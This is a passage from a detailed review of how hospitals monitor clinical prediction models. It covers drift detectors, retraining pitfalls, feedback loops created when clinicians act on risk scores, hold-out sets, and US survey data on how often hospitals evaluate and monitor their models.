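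Subasri and colleagues report that retraining raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with a locked model during the pandemic. That figure is almost certainly a misprint. AUROC can't exceed 1, so if the figure were correct, the locked model would have scored 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing, while the same type of model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the study's main diagnostic groups. The comparison supports the direction of the effect (P = .007) but not its size. The team also appears to have chosen the best settings on the same 18 months in which it measured the gain, which would exaggerate the benefit of retraining.

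Retraining needs outcome labels, although the detector does not. Deaths in hospital are quick to record, so the 60-day window was workable here. Retraining would be harder for a diagnosis that takes two months to confirm, and for any outcome that clinicians change by acting on the score.

### A monitoring service at two NHS trusts

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a platform that monitors inputs, outputs and the behavior of human readers together. Each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary results. The team included staff of Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

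Luis and colleagues simulated a deployment at two large trusts in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) by running stored chest X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other, through two commercial AI products. Results reached the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image arrived. The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the team extracted the second site's data after that, so they could report input and output monitoring for the first site only. They treat the loss as a finding and recommend longer retention and automatic archiving.

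To monitor inputs, the platform reduced each X-ray's representation to 27 numbers and computed Hotelling's T², the sum of their squares after scaling each to a standard deviation of 1. A high value means the image is far from the average one. The platform flagged 78 of the 898 scans, and most had problems such as poor positioning or a visible implant.

However, the team set the limit slightly above the 90th percentile of the same 898 scans, so the platform would have flagged just under a tenth of them whatever the quality of the images. Luis and colleagues also don't report how many of the other 820 scans had similar problems. The test finds unusual single images, which Guan and colleagues call anomalies to distinguish them from drift, but it doesn't show whether the images changed over time.

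To monitor outputs, the platform ran a CUSUM chart for each finding that each product reports, adjusted for age and sex. One set of charts tested for a doubling of the odds of a positive result and another for a halving. The team simulated 5,000 runs per finding with no change and set each chart's limit so that about 5% of the runs gave a false alarm. The real data produced four signals. Diffuse upper airspace opacity and mediastinal mass appeared more often than expected, and two findings about the aorta appeared less often.

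Four signals are what chance alone would produce from 80 charts, two for each of the 40 findings to watch for changes in both directions. The team didn't correct for the number of charts and says some signals may be due to chance. Neither company updated its product during the study and nobody introduced a known fault, so the results can't show how quickly the charts would detect a real fault.

For the third part, four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's results on 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement didn't rise at the first site. At the second, the fitted agreement rate rose from about 70% to 83%, though no single reader crossed a control limit. Rising agreement may mean that readers had stopped checking or that they had learned when the AI was reliable. The study didn't have a correct answer for each X-ray, so it couldn't show which.

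### Five extra models for brain bleeds

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, used disagreement between models to check a commercial product one scan at a time. Their Ensembled Monitoring Model consists of five networks that look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. A hospital runs them alongside the product, whose workings it can't inspect. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* compares the system to a real-time second opinion.

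The team trained the networks on 18,370 public scans and tested them on 2,919 from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed a bleed.

| Scans | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

When all five networks agreed with the product, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 65% when at least one disagreed. But in 138 cases, nearly a quarter of the product's mistakes, all six models made the same error, mostly on very small bleeds or features that resemble them. Fang and colleagues worry that full agreement in these cases could give doctors false confidence. The product's maker doesn't disclose its training data, so the product may have learned from the same public scans as the five networks, which would make shared mistakes more likely.

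The published counts imply that the product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds. Under the alert rules, the system lowered its confidence in a reported bleed when three or more of the five networks disagreed with the product, but lowered its confidence in a report of no bleed only when all five disagreed. Fang and colleagues compared the resulting gain in accuracy with the share of scans that doctors would recheck unnecessarily, assuming that a recheck always finds the right answer.

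| Share of scans with a bleed | Product reports a bleed: gain / needless rechecks | Product reports none: gain / needless rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% / 0.89% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% / 0.45% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% / 0.14% | 0.41% / 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that checking negative results was worthwhile only where bleeds were common. At Stanford, 35% of inpatient scans showed a bleed, compared with 6.5% of emergency scans.

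This comparison treats a needless recheck and a missed bleed as equally bad. In 1,000 scans with 50 bleeds, the product would miss about 20. The system would catch about four of those and prompt about 13 unnecessary rechecks, which many radiologists would probably accept. The greater weakness is that about 16 bleeds would still go unnoticed.

The system needs no labels while it runs, but its performance kept improving until the team had trained on about 10,000 labelled scans. Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track the rate of agreement over time to detect drift, but they didn't test this.

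### The dispute over monitoring without labels

Kore and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor the data as well as the model's accuracy. In their X-ray data, the model's average AUROC barely changed when COVID-19 arrived, but a drift detector detected the shift in the data after a delay. They propose using a detector to decide when to pay for new labels.

It can also show when an audit has become unrepresentative. Suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and a hospital checks it on 90 men and ten women each month because those are the usual proportions. The audit reports 91%. If the patients become 90% women, true accuracy falls to 81%, but the audit still reports 91% until someone notices that the patients have changed. (The example adapts one from Kore and colleagues.)

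*CheXstray* (2022) supports the case for drift detectors. It combined image representations, patient and scanner data, and model outputs into a measure of drift in chest X-rays, and found that the measure correlated with checks that used labels.

A correlation in one set of images doesn't make drift a reliable sign of harm, however. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a simple counterexample. If an input is random noise that the model ignores, shifting it changes the data but not the accuracy. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) found something similar in chest X-rays taken in Massachusetts over 18 months around the start of the pandemic. Its detector found a clear change, but the model's performance on lung opacity improved from May 2020. Performance on pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) had varied so widely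 before that nobody could say whether drift affected it.

Concept drift can also lower accuracy while the inputs stay the same. No detector without labels can find this, because the scores and any statistic computed from the inputs or scores also stay the same. In the veterans' hospitals that Davis and colleagues studied, inputs alone could not have shown how much of the models' growing overestimate came from better care.

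Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to build a detector that ignores harmless shifts. Their method, D3M, gives a neural network a final layer that can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions, all consistent with the training data. These versions should agree on familiar patients and diverge on unfamiliar ones. For a sample of patients, D3M finds the version that disagrees with the main model most often and records the share of patients on whom they disagree. It does this for many random samples of reference patients to establish what is normal, and raises an alarm if the share among recent patients is higher than in, say, 95% of those samples.

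The team tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days among internal medicine patients. The model was trained on data from before 2018 and stayed accurate in later half-years. D3M seldom raised an alarm, while the other detectors did so more often. When the team trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, accuracy fell clearly, and all the detectors, including D3M, detected the change. On a small heart disease data set, D3M's detection rate was unstable, at 38% with ten patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50. D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about how outcomes relate to inputs, so changed outcomes remain a problem for it. It also needs a neural network that its users can modify, which rules out Control Tower's decision trees and most commercial products.

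Drift detectors that don't use outcome labels are most useful for finding broken data feeds, since a renamed test or a wrong unit changes the data even when outcomes are unknown. This is very useful to a hospital because data and infrastructure faults made up nearly all of Mayo's error log. These detectors give much weaker evidence about a model's accuracy.

### Testing accuracy separately

Dolin and colleagues propose treating a change in the data and a loss of performance as two separate questions, each with its own statistical test. A test starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence is strong. In the test for data change, the null hypothesis is that recent and reference data come from the same distribution:

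P_recent = P_reference

In the test for performance, M is a measure such as accuracy or sensitivity, and τ is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate:

M_reference − M_recent ≤ τ

Testing for performance loss separately from drift makes a hospital decide in advance how much loss matters clinically, which a drift test alone does not require. It also stops a team from treating every drift alert as evidence that the model is failing, or the absence of alerts as evidence that it isn't.

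The performance test needs labels, which accumulate slowly on a single ward. Suppose WardRisk pages the nurse for 75% of patients who deteriorate, the team will accept a drop to 70%, and 5% of patients deteriorate. If the true figure has fallen to 60%, a test with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 136 deteriorations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That means about 2,700 patients, or eight months on a ward with 4,000 a year. If the figure has fallen only to 65%, the test needs about 530 deteriorations, which would take more than two and a half years. These calculations assume that the team knows the original 75% exactly. In practice it wouldn't, so the test would need more cases.

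Dolin and colleagues suggest running the performance test only after a test has found a change in the data. This saves labels when the inputs shift, but their test for concept drift also needs labels because it compares inputs and outcomes together. A hospital that waited for a change in inputs alone before checking accuracy would never look for a change in outcomes among similar patients.

They also propose choosing which cases to label, for example those on which several models disagree, because these show more about where the model is failing. Such cases are harder than average, so the hospital would have to weight them to estimate overall accuracy. They suggest testing whether the model's mistakes have become more common among particular kinds of patients, which can reveal a failure in one group even when average accuracy stays the same. The smaller each group is, the longer it takes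 to collect enough labels.

The choice of null hypothesis matters most for small hospitals. In the performance test above, the null hypothesis is that the model is still good enough, so a hospital with 20 labelled deteriorations would usually fail to reject it even if the model had become much worse. A hospital that wants assurance should instead take as its null hypothesis that performance has dropped too far, and require enough labelled cases to reject it.

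## Why outcomes mislead once clinicians act on the model

Accuracy tests treat the recorded outcome as the correct answer. But when a model is used as intended, staff see the score and treat the patient before the outcome occurs. The EHR then records what happened after treatment, while the model predicted what would happen without it.

### A useful model that looks wrong

Suppose WardRisk gives 100 patients a risk of 40%, and 40 of them would in fact deteriorate under usual care. Its pages bring doctors to the bedside early, and their treatment halves the risk, so only 20 patients deteriorate. On a calibration chart, WardRisk now seems to predict twice the true risk, because the treatment it prompted prevented the other 20 cases.

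AUROC drops too. Suppose the ward has another 900 patients who all score 5%, and their care doesn't change. AUROC is 0.70 if doctors ignore the pages and 0.61 if they respond.

Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective a model is, the faster its performance appears to degrade. When treatment prevents a predicted deterioration, the record looks the same as a false alarm, so the same number of deteriorations can have different explanations. The table shows this for 100 patients who all scored 40%.

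| Risk without treatment | Effect of treatment | Patients who deteriorate | The score of 40% was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Halves the risk | 20 | Right |
| 20% | None | 20 | Twice the true risk |
| 80% | Halves the risk | 40 | Half the true risk |
| 40% | None | 40 | Right, but acting on it achieved nothing |

A perfect match between predictions and outcomes therefore does not prove that a model is successful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, then either the treatments stayed the same or they changed only for patients on whom they have no effect.

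### How the score becomes one of the causes

Before a hospital deploys a model, a patient's condition affects the outcome directly and through the care that clinicians would give anyway. After deployment, the condition also affects the model's score, which affects the clinician's decision and, through it, the outcome. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) notes that once every patient has a score, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

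The way a model affects outcomes through clinicians' decisions can change even if the model is locked. Those decisions also depend on things other than the patient, such as how well the model has performed recently. Clinicians' earlier experience with TREWS, a sepsis warning system, affected how likely they were to respond to it (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*).

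*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) describes a sequence that runs from model use to the clinician's decision, the treatment staff deliver, and the outcome. Clinicians may follow a recommendation strictly or modify it, and staff may carry out the decision fully or only as far as resources allow. "Using the model" can therefore mean four different kinds of care, each with its own outcomes.

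Models can overestimate risk for reasons other than successful treatment. The kidney injury models that Davis and colleagues tested on veterans' records predicted too many cases, although nobody was using them to treat patients. Something else had changed, and a calibration chart alone can't show whether successful treatment or another change caused an overestimate.

### What retraining does

If a model predicts 40 deteriorations and 20 occur, the team may retrain it on recent data. Suppose the hospital using WardRisk immediately sends a doctor to any patient who scores 30% or more, and the team retrains the model every year.

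| Version | Data used for training | Score for these patients | Doctor sent | Deteriorations per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before WardRisk | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | Patients treated under version 1 | 20% | No | 40 |
| 3 | Patients left untreated under version 2 | 40% | Yes | 20 |

Version 2 is trained on data in which these patients do well, but it doesn't account for the doctors' visits that keep them well. So the hospital stops sending doctors, and 20 more patients deteriorate. Liley and colleagues compare this to influenza vaccination. Once most people are vaccinated, the disease looks rare, and a new risk assessment could suggest that vaccination is no longer needed.

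Their proof shows that repeated retraining can make the score swing between two values forever, as it does here, or settle. A score near its resting point settles there if raising it by one percentage point lowers the later risk by less than one point. Suppose staff respond in proportion to the score, so that a score of *s* reduces a 40% risk to 40% × (1 − *s*). Version 1 scores these patients at 40%, and 24 in 100 deteriorate. Retraining then gives scores of 24%, 30% and 28%, and the score eventually settles at about 29%. The model is now perfectly calibrated, but 29 patients in 100 deteriorate, compared with 24 under version 1.

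The proof assumes that each version learns only from the latest patients and that the disease and the clinicians' responses stay the same. Using older data as well could reveal the swings, but Liley and colleagues warn that a team would struggle to tell whether an old model had become inaccurate because of drift or because of treatment. If a live system were trained only on the latest 60 days, which worked best in the Toronto simulation, almost all its training data would come from patients whose care the model had influenced.

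*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), a simulation study led by Akhil Vaid at Mount Sinai in New York, used 130,000 intensive care admissions at two health systems to estimate how much models deteriorate when clinicians act on their predictions. The researchers varied how well treatment worked and how often clinicians followed the model, and they set each model to catch 90% of deaths. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) after a single retraining.

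Models also made each other less accurate. A model predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the researchers built it after a kidney injury model was in use. When both ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These losses come from simulated treatment, and according to the study, hospitals rarely know in advance how well treatment will work or how often staff will follow the model. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* says the findings underscore the need to track which patients the predictions affected.

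### Predictions that confirm themselves

The opposite problem arises when a poor prognosis leads to less care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Because ECMO is scarce and can cause serious complications, a hospital might reserve it for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as predicted. Retraining on such cases lowers the estimate to 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

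Van Amsterdam's team describes a cancer centre that wants to reduce overtreatment with palliative radiotherapy. The centre uses a model to reserve the treatment for patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the centre treats the patients who benefit less.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. When everyone is treated, the model's AUROC is 0.60. When the centre withholds treatment from the second group, 20 more patients die and the AUROC rises to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. A calibration check would reveal the harm at first, since the model predicted 40 survivors in that group and only 20 lived. After retraining, the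 model would predict 20% survival and the check would no longer reveal the harm.

Whether a change in AUROC is good or bad therefore depends on who received treatment before clinicians used the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out all the cases for a simplified setting.

| The model directs treatment to | Before the model, staff treated | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
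| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The setting is simpler than most wards, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, an unchanged mix of patients, and an earlier policy that treated everybody or nobody. In numerical experiments, harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC even without extreme treatment effects. The researchers recommend the table only for judging models that hospitals have already deployed without proper evaluation.

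They also suggest that successful treatment might partly explain results such as the poor AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. That is possible, but the same version also did badly at one health system when it ran silently, so successful treatment is unlikely to be the main explanation.

### Withholding scores from a random group

The most direct remedy is a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom clinicians receive no scores. These patients' outcomes show the risk under usual care, so a team can use them to check the model and retrain it.

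*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The ASPRE score helps doctors decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but has slight risks of its own. A score refitted to recent pregnancies would underestimate the danger for the kinds of women whom aspirin had protected. In a hold-out set, doctors would prescribe aspirin by their usual judgement.

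If the group that goes without the score is too small, the updated score will be inaccurate for everyone, and if it is too large, many women lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the combined harm can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients, so eight times as many patients could mean about four times as much harm. The proof assumes that risks drift gradually and that a more accurate score prevents more harm.

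A single ward has few patients. Suppose WardRisk's team wants to know whether patients who score 40% really have that risk or only 20%. A test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 35 such patients whose scores are hidden from clinicians. If their risk really is 40% and treatment would have halved it, about seven of them will deteriorate who would have stayed well had clinicians seen their scores. If 100 patients a year score 40% and the ward hides one in ten of those scores, the test takes three and a half years.

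The ethical objection is that the hospital knowingly withholds information that could have protected those seven patients, partly to improve a tool for other people. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines the practice under the principles of doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices and treating people fairly, and compares it with randomized trials.

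Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a hold-out set is often the less ethical choice. A hold-out set confines the harm from inaccurate predictions to one group, whereas the alternatives leave the score inaccurate for the whole population. This is a good argument about total harm, but it doesn't settle what a hospital owes the people in the group. The argument is weaker when a trial has shown that the model saves lives than when nobody knows whether it helps. Feng and colleagues note that hospital quality improvement normally allows only minor departures from standard care, so a hold-out set may need the same approval as research.

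Researchers can also run a cluster-randomized trial, in which they randomly assign wards or teams to work with or without the model and compare their patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are costly and can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

A hospital could also pause its response to the model for everyone. But as Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, it might then have to furlough or reassign the team that delivers the treatment. A randomized trial keeps that team working.

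Researchers normally measure a model's accuracy only on a trial's untreated patients. Chen and colleagues use the treated patients too. They estimate how likely each kind of patient is to have the outcome without treatment and how much treatment helps, then reweight the treated patients to resemble an untreated group. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, this identified the better of two models more reliably than using the untreated patients alone. The method works only if both estimates are good, which is hard to achieve in a small trial.

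Where randomizing isn't possible, a method called regression discontinuity can compare patients just below and just above the paging threshold. Patients who score 14.9% and 15.1% are almost identical, but WardRisk pages the nurse only about those at 15.1%. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts the method to models that keep updating, in which earlier patients' outcomes affect later patients' scores. The comparison shows the effect of a page near the threshold, but it can't show whether a score of 40% is accurate.

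### Using patients whose clinicians did not act

An easier option is to check the model only on patients whom clinicians left untreated. No new treatment altered their outcomes, but they aren't a random group. Suppose WardRisk gives 100 patients a risk score of 40%, and doctors visit them, treat 70 and leave 30 who look well. If eight of the 30 deteriorate, the observed risk is 27%, so the score looks too high even though it was right for the 100 as a whole.

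Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show that a team can still monitor untreated patients for changes in calibration under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same score and recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to the patient's untreated risk. This condition fails if doctors treat someone differently because they look well and the EHR doesn't record what the doctors saw. The second is that the bias in doctors' choices stays constant. Then 27% becomes the baseline for untreated patients, and a rise to 40% is a real warning that calibration has changed.

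Outcomes in untreated patients can show that something has changed without showing the true risk, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reject using these patients in place of a hold-out set when a team retrains a model.

The method also depends on how much clinicians trust the model. Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the change in risk was concentrated among high-risk patients, detection took much longer, because few of those patients remained untreated. In another simulation, clinicians changed their treatment habits just as the risk changed, and the chance of detecting the change in risk fell by 30%. This could happen on a ward if clinicians notice that a model has become unreliable and start relying on their own judgement.

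The team also tried its method on a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The locked version set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. To avoid a hidden bias, a team has to use different patients for retraining and monitoring, which leaves fewer for each.

### Modelling the treatment

Statistical adjustment is a way to estimate, from ordinary records, the risk patients would have had without treatment. Inverse probability weighting gives untreated patients extra weight to represent similar patients whom doctors treated. If doctors treat 80% of patients with a predicted risk of 40%, each untreated patient in that group counts five times.

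The method requires that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If the hospital treats everyone above a threshold, there are no untreated patients above it to weight, as Chen and colleagues note. This is more likely when the model is better and clinicians follow it more closely. The method also requires that the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the outcome, and nobody can verify that from the records alone.

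A model can instead predict each patient's risk both with and without treatment. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulated such a model for unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, with an early follow-up appointment as the treatment. The study compared six monitoring procedures with a naive check that ignored the effect of treatment.

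The naive check was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients but one of the slowest in other scenarios. Among the procedures that accounted for treatment, the best looked for groups in which the predictions were too extreme. It needed no weights because it compared each patient's outcome with the prediction for the care that patient received.

Randomizing treatment helped less than expected. It sped up detection when the change affected patients who had follow-up appointments, because it put more patients in that group, but slowed detection when the change affected patients without appointments. With the best procedure, randomized and ordinary data gave similar results. Feng and colleagues conclude that a hospital could reasonably use ordinary data in this case, but it would still have to assume that the records contain everything relevant, and it might first have to recalibrate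 the model.

Two-risk models are also hard to test. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that its main tests assumed the estimated treatment effects were correct. The weighting method would have avoided that circularity, but it needs two assumptions, and the study's data supported neither. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists a detector designed to tell whether a change in the data came from the model's influence or from outside.

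### Measuring what happens before the outcome

WardRisk's team could collect some useful evidence before treatment can change anything. When a doctor answers a page, the team could record whether the doctor agrees that the patient is getting worse, much as Mayo's palliative care specialists record whether they agree with Control Tower. It could also record the lactate level in blood drawn before treatment starts.

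These intermediate measures take staff time, and they show how ill a patient is now, which is only a guide to what would have happened next. The score can also influence the doctor's opinion. Feng and colleagues' 2022 article on quality improvement describes researchers who were updating a delirium model and had to hide its predictions from the people assessing patients. Intermediate measures also miss patients the model should have flagged but didn't, unless staff check a sample of patients with low scores.

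Monitoring the process means recording whether staff saw the page, how soon a doctor came and what treatment followed. This takes little work if the EHR already has the timestamps, and it narrows down the explanations for a gap between predicted and observed outcomes. Suppose WardRisk gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, and 20 deteriorate. If doctors treated only ten of the patients, according to the log, and those ten were typical, even a perfect treatment would have prevented only about four deteriorations, so WardRisk overestimates risk. If doctors treated 95 and trials show that the treatment halves the risk, the team should expect about 21 deteriorations, so the result is consistent with an accurate model.

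Balcarcel and colleagues similarly argue that if a model seems inaccurate but clinicians follow it closely, that could be a sign of success and a reason to use it more widely. But adherence alone doesn't prove success, because staff may follow a model that overestimates risk and give a treatment that does nothing.

### When the prediction-bias check misleads

Sculley and colleagues recommended comparing the number of events a model predicts with the number that occur. This works well when the prediction already accounts for the action that follows it. An advertising model, for example, typically predicts whether someone will click on an advertisement if shown it. WardRisk predicts what will happen under usual care, but its pages are meant to change that care.

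The earlier example of 1,000 patients, in which a working WardRisk predicted 50 deteriorations and 50 occurred, assumed that the pages had no effect. If the pages prevent 14 of those deteriorations, the check compares 50 predicted with 36 observed. That gap is about 2.1 standard deviations, enough to make a working model look faulty.

The broken lactate search lowers the predicted number of deteriorations to 36 and reduces the number of pages. If the remaining pages prevent seven deteriorations, 43 patients deteriorate. The gap between 36 and 43 is only about 1.2 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, so the check would probably miss a fault it would have caught if nobody had acted on the scores.

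Comparing predictions with outcomes is still reliable when clinicians don't see the predictions, as when a model runs silently or for patients in a hold-out set. It also works for findings that treatment can't undo, such as a bleed already visible on a CT scan, provided that patients get a definitive diagnosis regardless of the model's output. If only positive results lead to further tests, the cases the model misses never enter the records.

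On a live ward, fewer deteriorations than predicted may mean that the model overestimates risk or that treatment works. Successful treatment can't explain more deteriorations than predicted, so an excess always deserves investigation. The best place to look is among patients who scored below the paging threshold, since no page changed their care. The lactate fault would show up there, because patients with a score of 8% but a true risk of 19% would deteriorate at more than twice the predicted rate.

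## What hospitals do: surveys, interviews and published plans

A hospital notices an excess of unpredicted deteriorations only if someone compares the scores with the outcomes. The best evidence on how many US hospitals do this comes from a yearly information technology survey run by the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, and funded by ASTP, the federal health technology office.

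*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI integrated with their EHR in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Predictive AI here means any statistical model that classifies people or gives them a risk score, including models of WardRisk's kind and models that predict missed appointments. Among hospitals with such models, 82% had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy, 74% had evaluated at least some for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some after launch.

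| Check, using the hospital's own data (2024) | All or most models | Some or few models | No models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 3% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 5% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 3% | 18% |

The "no models" column is approximate because it is the remainder after the published figures. Very few hospitals reported doing no monitoring. But the survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, and at nearly one in five hospitals that person couldn't say whether anyone monitored the models.

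The monitoring figures are for 2024 only. In ASTP's web version of the brief, the chart's text description dates them to 2023, but the 2023 questionnaire didn't ask about monitoring. The survey therefore can't show whether monitoring increased from 2023 to 2024.

### How 61% and 80% can describe the same hospitals

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analyzed the 2023 round in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* and found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias. The federal brief gives 80% and 73% for the same year. The two analyses appear to use the same hospitals, because MedTech Dive reports that Nong's team counted 1,696 with models, the same number as in the federal brief's 2023 sample.

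The gap comes from what counts as evaluating. The questionnaire asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated, with the options all, most, some, few, none and "don't know". Chang and colleagues count every answer from "few" upwards as evaluating. Their 80% for accuracy combines the 63% of hospitals that had evaluated all or most models with the 17% that had evaluated some or few. For bias, the same two groups are 44% and 29%, which add up to their 73%. The figures from Nong and colleagues almost exactly match the shares for all or most models.

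Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analyzed the same survey separately and got 62.6% and 45% for all or most models. Blank answers and different ways of weighting the sample could account for the remaining difference of one or two points. The analyses agree because they use the same data, so they don't confirm one another as separate surveys would.

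How "don't know" answers are counted also affects the figures. In the evaluation results, Chang and colleagues include hospitals that gave this answer in the total, which counts them as not monitoring. Excluding them raises the share that monitored at least some models from 79% to about 96%, and the share that monitored all or most from 58% to about 71%. The brief's 71% adoption figure, by contrast, excludes hospitals that didn't know whether they used predictive AI.

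Survey results also depend on which hospitals are counted. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) included hospitals whose models run outside the EHR and found that 53.3% monitored most or all of their models in 2024. About a third did not evaluate most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after launch.

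At least one later review has misread the numbers. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* says that only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their models after launch in 2024, but that is the share that monitored all or most of their models. It also says that most of those hospitals lacked continuous drift detection, which the survey did not ask about.

The change in evaluation rates between 2023 and 2024 is clearer than the rates themselves. The share of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias, while the share that had evaluated any barely changed. Hospitals that already tested some of their models were apparently testing more of them.

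### Who answers, and for whom

The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024, when 2,253 hospitals replied. Huang and colleagues found that hospitals that didn't reply were more often small, rural and independent. All the published analyses give extra weight to respondents that resemble the missing hospitals. This corrects for size and location, but not for anything the researchers couldn't measure, such as whether IT directors with no monitoring programme are less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

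The differences between hospitals that did reply are large. These are the shares with predictive AI that monitored all or most of their models in 2024:

| Hospitals | Share | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 38% | Members of a multi-hospital system | 62% |
| Under 100 beds | 53% | 400 beds or more | 65% |
| Rural | 51% | Urban | 62% |
| Other EHR suppliers | 49% | Market-leading EHR supplier | 63% |
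| Non-profit | 56% | For-profit | 81% |

The for-profit figure probably overstates how many separate teams are monitoring. In 2024, 83% of for-profit hospitals also reported evaluating models for accuracy and 83% for bias; in 2023, both figures were 85%. Answers this uniform are more likely if a few chains answered for all their sites than if hundreds of hospitals decided independently. The question covers evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could truthfully report that all its models had been tested when head office had tested them on patients in another state.

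Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models on their own data if they had built some themselves, had high operating margins or belonged to a system. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, evaluation was also more common at hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risk than at those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons Nong's team suggested for not evaluating models: cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial reward, underestimating the harm, and a belief that evaluation isn't required. These are informed guesses, because the survey had no question about reasons.

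### What counts as monitoring

The questionnaire never defines monitoring. Suppose a hospital has ten models, and an analyst compares the scores of eight with patient outcomes in their first month and never checks them again. Another hospital with ten models checks WardRisk after every hourly run and has an engineer on call, but ignores the other nine. On the 2024 form, the first hospital would tick "most models" and the second would tick "few". The 58% would therefore include the first hospital but not the second, even though the second would catch a broken feed the same day.

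The wording has since changed. The *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asks about "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring of accuracy, bias or impact", and the American Hospital Association (2026) kept those words in the next questionnaire. Both also ask the question separately for generative AI. The new wording is clearer, but it seems to leave out checks on uptime, missing inputs and the age of the data. Those checks would have caught nearly all the faults in Mayo's log. Neither form asks how often a hospital monitors, with what tools, or what it does when something changes.

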